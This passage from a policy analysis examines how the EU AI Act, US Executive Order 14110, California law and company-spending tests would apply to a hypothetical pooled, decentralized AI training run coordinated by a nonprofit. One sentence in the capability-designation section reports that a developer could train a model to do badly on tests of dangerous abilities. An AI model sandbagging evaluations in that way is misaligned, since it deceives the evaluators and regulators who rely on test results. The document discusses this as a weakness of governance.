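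The nonprofit clearly fits this description. It holds the training plan and the records, so it can estimate the total, notify a regulator and test the model. It can also change the plan if a test reveals a danger. None of the contributors can do all of this.

A separate duty to release responsibly would cover the version with no coordinator. But each of the 320 contributors has a full copy of the model and could publish it. The duties might then fall on a volunteer who had no influence on the training but uploaded the files first. Everyone would have an incentive to wait for someone else to publish the model.

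Shifting the duty to the website that hosts the model would not help much. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that platforms probably couldn't meet many of a provider's obligations, because they distribute models rather than develop them. They add that it would be strange to regulate a simple repository such as Hugging Face the same way as a commercial platform. A host could reasonably have smaller duties, such as passing on reports of serious incidents.

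A duty on coordinators and releasers would still not cover a pool that has no coordinator and keeps its model private. It also can't stop a run that nobody controls. Ansari calls this the "no off-switch problem" of peer-to-peer training.

The cost to the nonprofit depends on what the law requires. The EU's full duties for models with systemic risk could take up a large part of a $3 million budget. Under Heim and Koessler's principle, the nonprofit would start with a notice, basic security and a set of tests, and would take on heavier duties only if the test results were worrying.

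However, there is a good argument against being too lenient with open projects. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that others can train an open model further and that its developer can't withdraw it after release. It suggests that at least some requirements should apply to open models at a lower threshold. The tests should therefore come before the nonprofit publishes the weights, even if the paperwork is light. With that condition, a coordinator's duty is the best of the five options for a run like this one, because it applies to the organization that can act and not to the contributors.

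### The size of hardware clusters

Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they were training a model. The requirement covered only clusters whose machines were in one data center and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second.

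The imagined pool falls far short of the order's threshold. Over 180 days it averages about 1.3 × 10^18 operations per second. Even if that is only 20 percent of its peak speed, the peak is 6.4 × 10^18, about a sixteenth of the threshold. The pool also isn't in one data center, so the threshold would have applied to each server separately. Each server has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^16, or one five-thousandth of the threshold.

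The cluster test would even miss a company that trained the same model in one place over the same period. At 40 percent utilization it would need about 3,200 H100s, with a combined peak speed of 3.2 × 10^18. A cluster just large enough to report could finish the job in six days:

(2 × 10^25) / (10^20 × 0.4) = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

Lowering the limit enough to cover each contributor's server would also cover many businesses that use similar machines for other work. Dropping the single-data-center condition would be more precise, but someone would then have to decide which scattered machines formed one cluster, which again requires knowing who is working together.

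A cluster test set at the original limit doesn't burden small open projects. Officials can use it to identify where the very largest runs could take place, so it may be useful alongside a compute threshold, but it can't replace one for pooled runs. The test lost its legal force along with the rest of the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to implement the order's reporting requirements, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the fate of the order's proposed rules as uncertain.

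### The size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to focus on companies rather than individual models. Their sample text covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer it as an illustration and say legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

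The nonprofit's budget is 0.3 percent of that limit, and adding the value of the contributors' hardware wouldn't change the result. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost $7 million, on what they call a rather optimistic assumption about rental prices. At that price, the imagined run would cost about $14 million, and at three times the price it would cost $42 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, $1 billion would pay for 1.4 × 10^27 operations, 14 times the threshold in the state laws.

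Ball and Ramakrishnan also refer to "closely related groups of entities" as possible targets, although their sample definition doesn't mention them. Covering groups would matter only if the law counted all of the contributors' AI spending, including spending unrelated to the pool. A large AI company could then bring the whole project under the law by lending it a server.

A revenue trigger works no better. The nonprofit's revenue would be far below the $500 million threshold that California uses for large developers, and it might earn nothing from the model.

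Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably not see this as a failure. They want regulators with little time and expertise to concentrate on the five to ten US firms at the frontier and to spare startups. Those firms would also struggle to evade a spending test by dividing a run, because a company that rents chips from ten cloud providers still pays all ten bills. A spending test can also cover dangers that counting operations would not reveal, such as a company's failure to protect a valuable training method from spies.

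A company test, though, in effect exempts pooled runs. That is reasonable while pools are far behind the leading companies, and it puts no burden on small open projects. It would be a poor choice if a pool ever produced a model dangerous in itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed approach, in which a property of a model triggers duties covering all of its developer's risky activities. That could cover the nonprofit, but it would bring back the question of how to count a model's compute.

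### Designation by capability

The European Commission can already designate a highly capable model whose training compute is below the threshold. Article 51 requires it to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU's market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

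The imagined model is already above 10^25 operations, so the Commission would not need to designate it. If designation were the only trigger, the Commission would probably not designate it unless it became very widely used, because it would be well behind the most advanced models. By the pattern in the DiLoCo experiments, 320 separate machines would need about 3.1 times as much compute as a central run to produce an equally capable model. The imagined model would therefore be only about as capable as one trained centrally with 6.5 × 10^24 operations.

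The main attraction of a capability test for pools is that, unlike a compute threshold, it would not penalize them for inefficient training and could catch an unusually dangerous small model.

But a capability-based trigger comes late. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that developers can reliably determine a model's capabilities only after training, that evaluators have no standard method, and that a developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. By the time the Commission had finished its assessment, thousands of people might have downloaded the nonprofit's weights. If the model had no provider, designation would create duties with no one to perform them.

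Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers may avoid looking for dangerous properties if finding them brings regulation. The EU procedure reduces this problem because the Commission can act without waiting for the developer, but much of the evidence may still have to come from the developer.

Meyers and colleagues prefer simple measures that don't depend on technology, such as the number of users. They argue that the number of users tracks how many people are exposed to a risk and is much harder to manipulate than compute. This measure works for a chatbot with accounts, but nobody would know how many people were running downloaded copies of the nonprofit's model, or how many users each copy had.

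Small open projects would have no systemic-risk duties until the Commission designated their model, but they would then face all of them with less warning than a compute threshold gives. Designation works best as a backup for the rare pooled model that turns out to be much more capable or widely used than expected from its total training compute.

### How the rules could change

Under Article 51(3), the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Another provision lets it update Annex XIII the same way. The Commission can't use Article 51(3) to change who counts as a provider.

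The Commission had listed a review of the threshold as a priority for 2026. The review had led to no known change by early October, even though Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. In the internal note that LexisNexis summarized, the systemic-risk criteria had a lower priority. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 to exclude ordinary models, the imagined pool would also fall below it, and its model could enter the systemic-risk class only by designation.

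Revising the Commission's guidelines would be easier. They date from 18 July 2025, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), and no revision was known as of early October 2026. The Commission could add a worked example of a pooled run, explain how to count rejected updates, and list the factors that make a coordinator or a consortium the provider. Meyers and colleagues go further and recommend that the AI Office reconsider the role of compute thresholds. Guidelines can't change the 10^25 presumption, though, because it is in the Act itself.

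An express duty on coordinators would need new legislation. The EU has shown that it can amend the Act fairly quickly. The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026. But National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models continue to apply as planned.

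California's procedure is slower. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts the Commission's power to amend its thresholds with SB 53, which requires only a yearly reassessment, starting in 2027. The Department of Technology could then propose defining "person" to include groups, or "developer" to include coordinators, but the Legislature would have to pass the change.

The Center for Data Innovation would prefer a single federal definition based on capabilities, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would develop and update. That could prevent the states' definitions from diverging. For a pool, the federal definition would also need to specify who has to test the model and report the results.
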